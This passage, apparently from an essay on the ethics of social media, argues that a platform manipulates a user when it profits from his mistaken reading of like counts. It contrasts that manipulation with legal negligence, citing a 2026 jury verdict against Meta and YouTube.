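The company's position is worse than the brewer's because it knows that Colin takes fifty likes as a measure of what people think of him, that the number depends heavily on its own ranking, and that he keeps posting partly because of this mistake. It could tell him how many people saw each post, or let him choose a chronological feed. If it does neither because his mistake is profitable, it is manipulating him, even if nobody there wants him to be angry. It is enough that the company intends him to keep posting and relies on a false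 impression it could easily correct.

If the company explained all this and Colin carried on, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker, but he might still have a complaint about harm. Courts have begun to consider such complaints. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Negligence in law means failing to take reasonable care to avoid harming people, whereas Klenk's kind means failing to care whether people see their reasons. A company could explain its ranking perfectly and still be legally negligent if it knew that explanations don't help children stop using its app.
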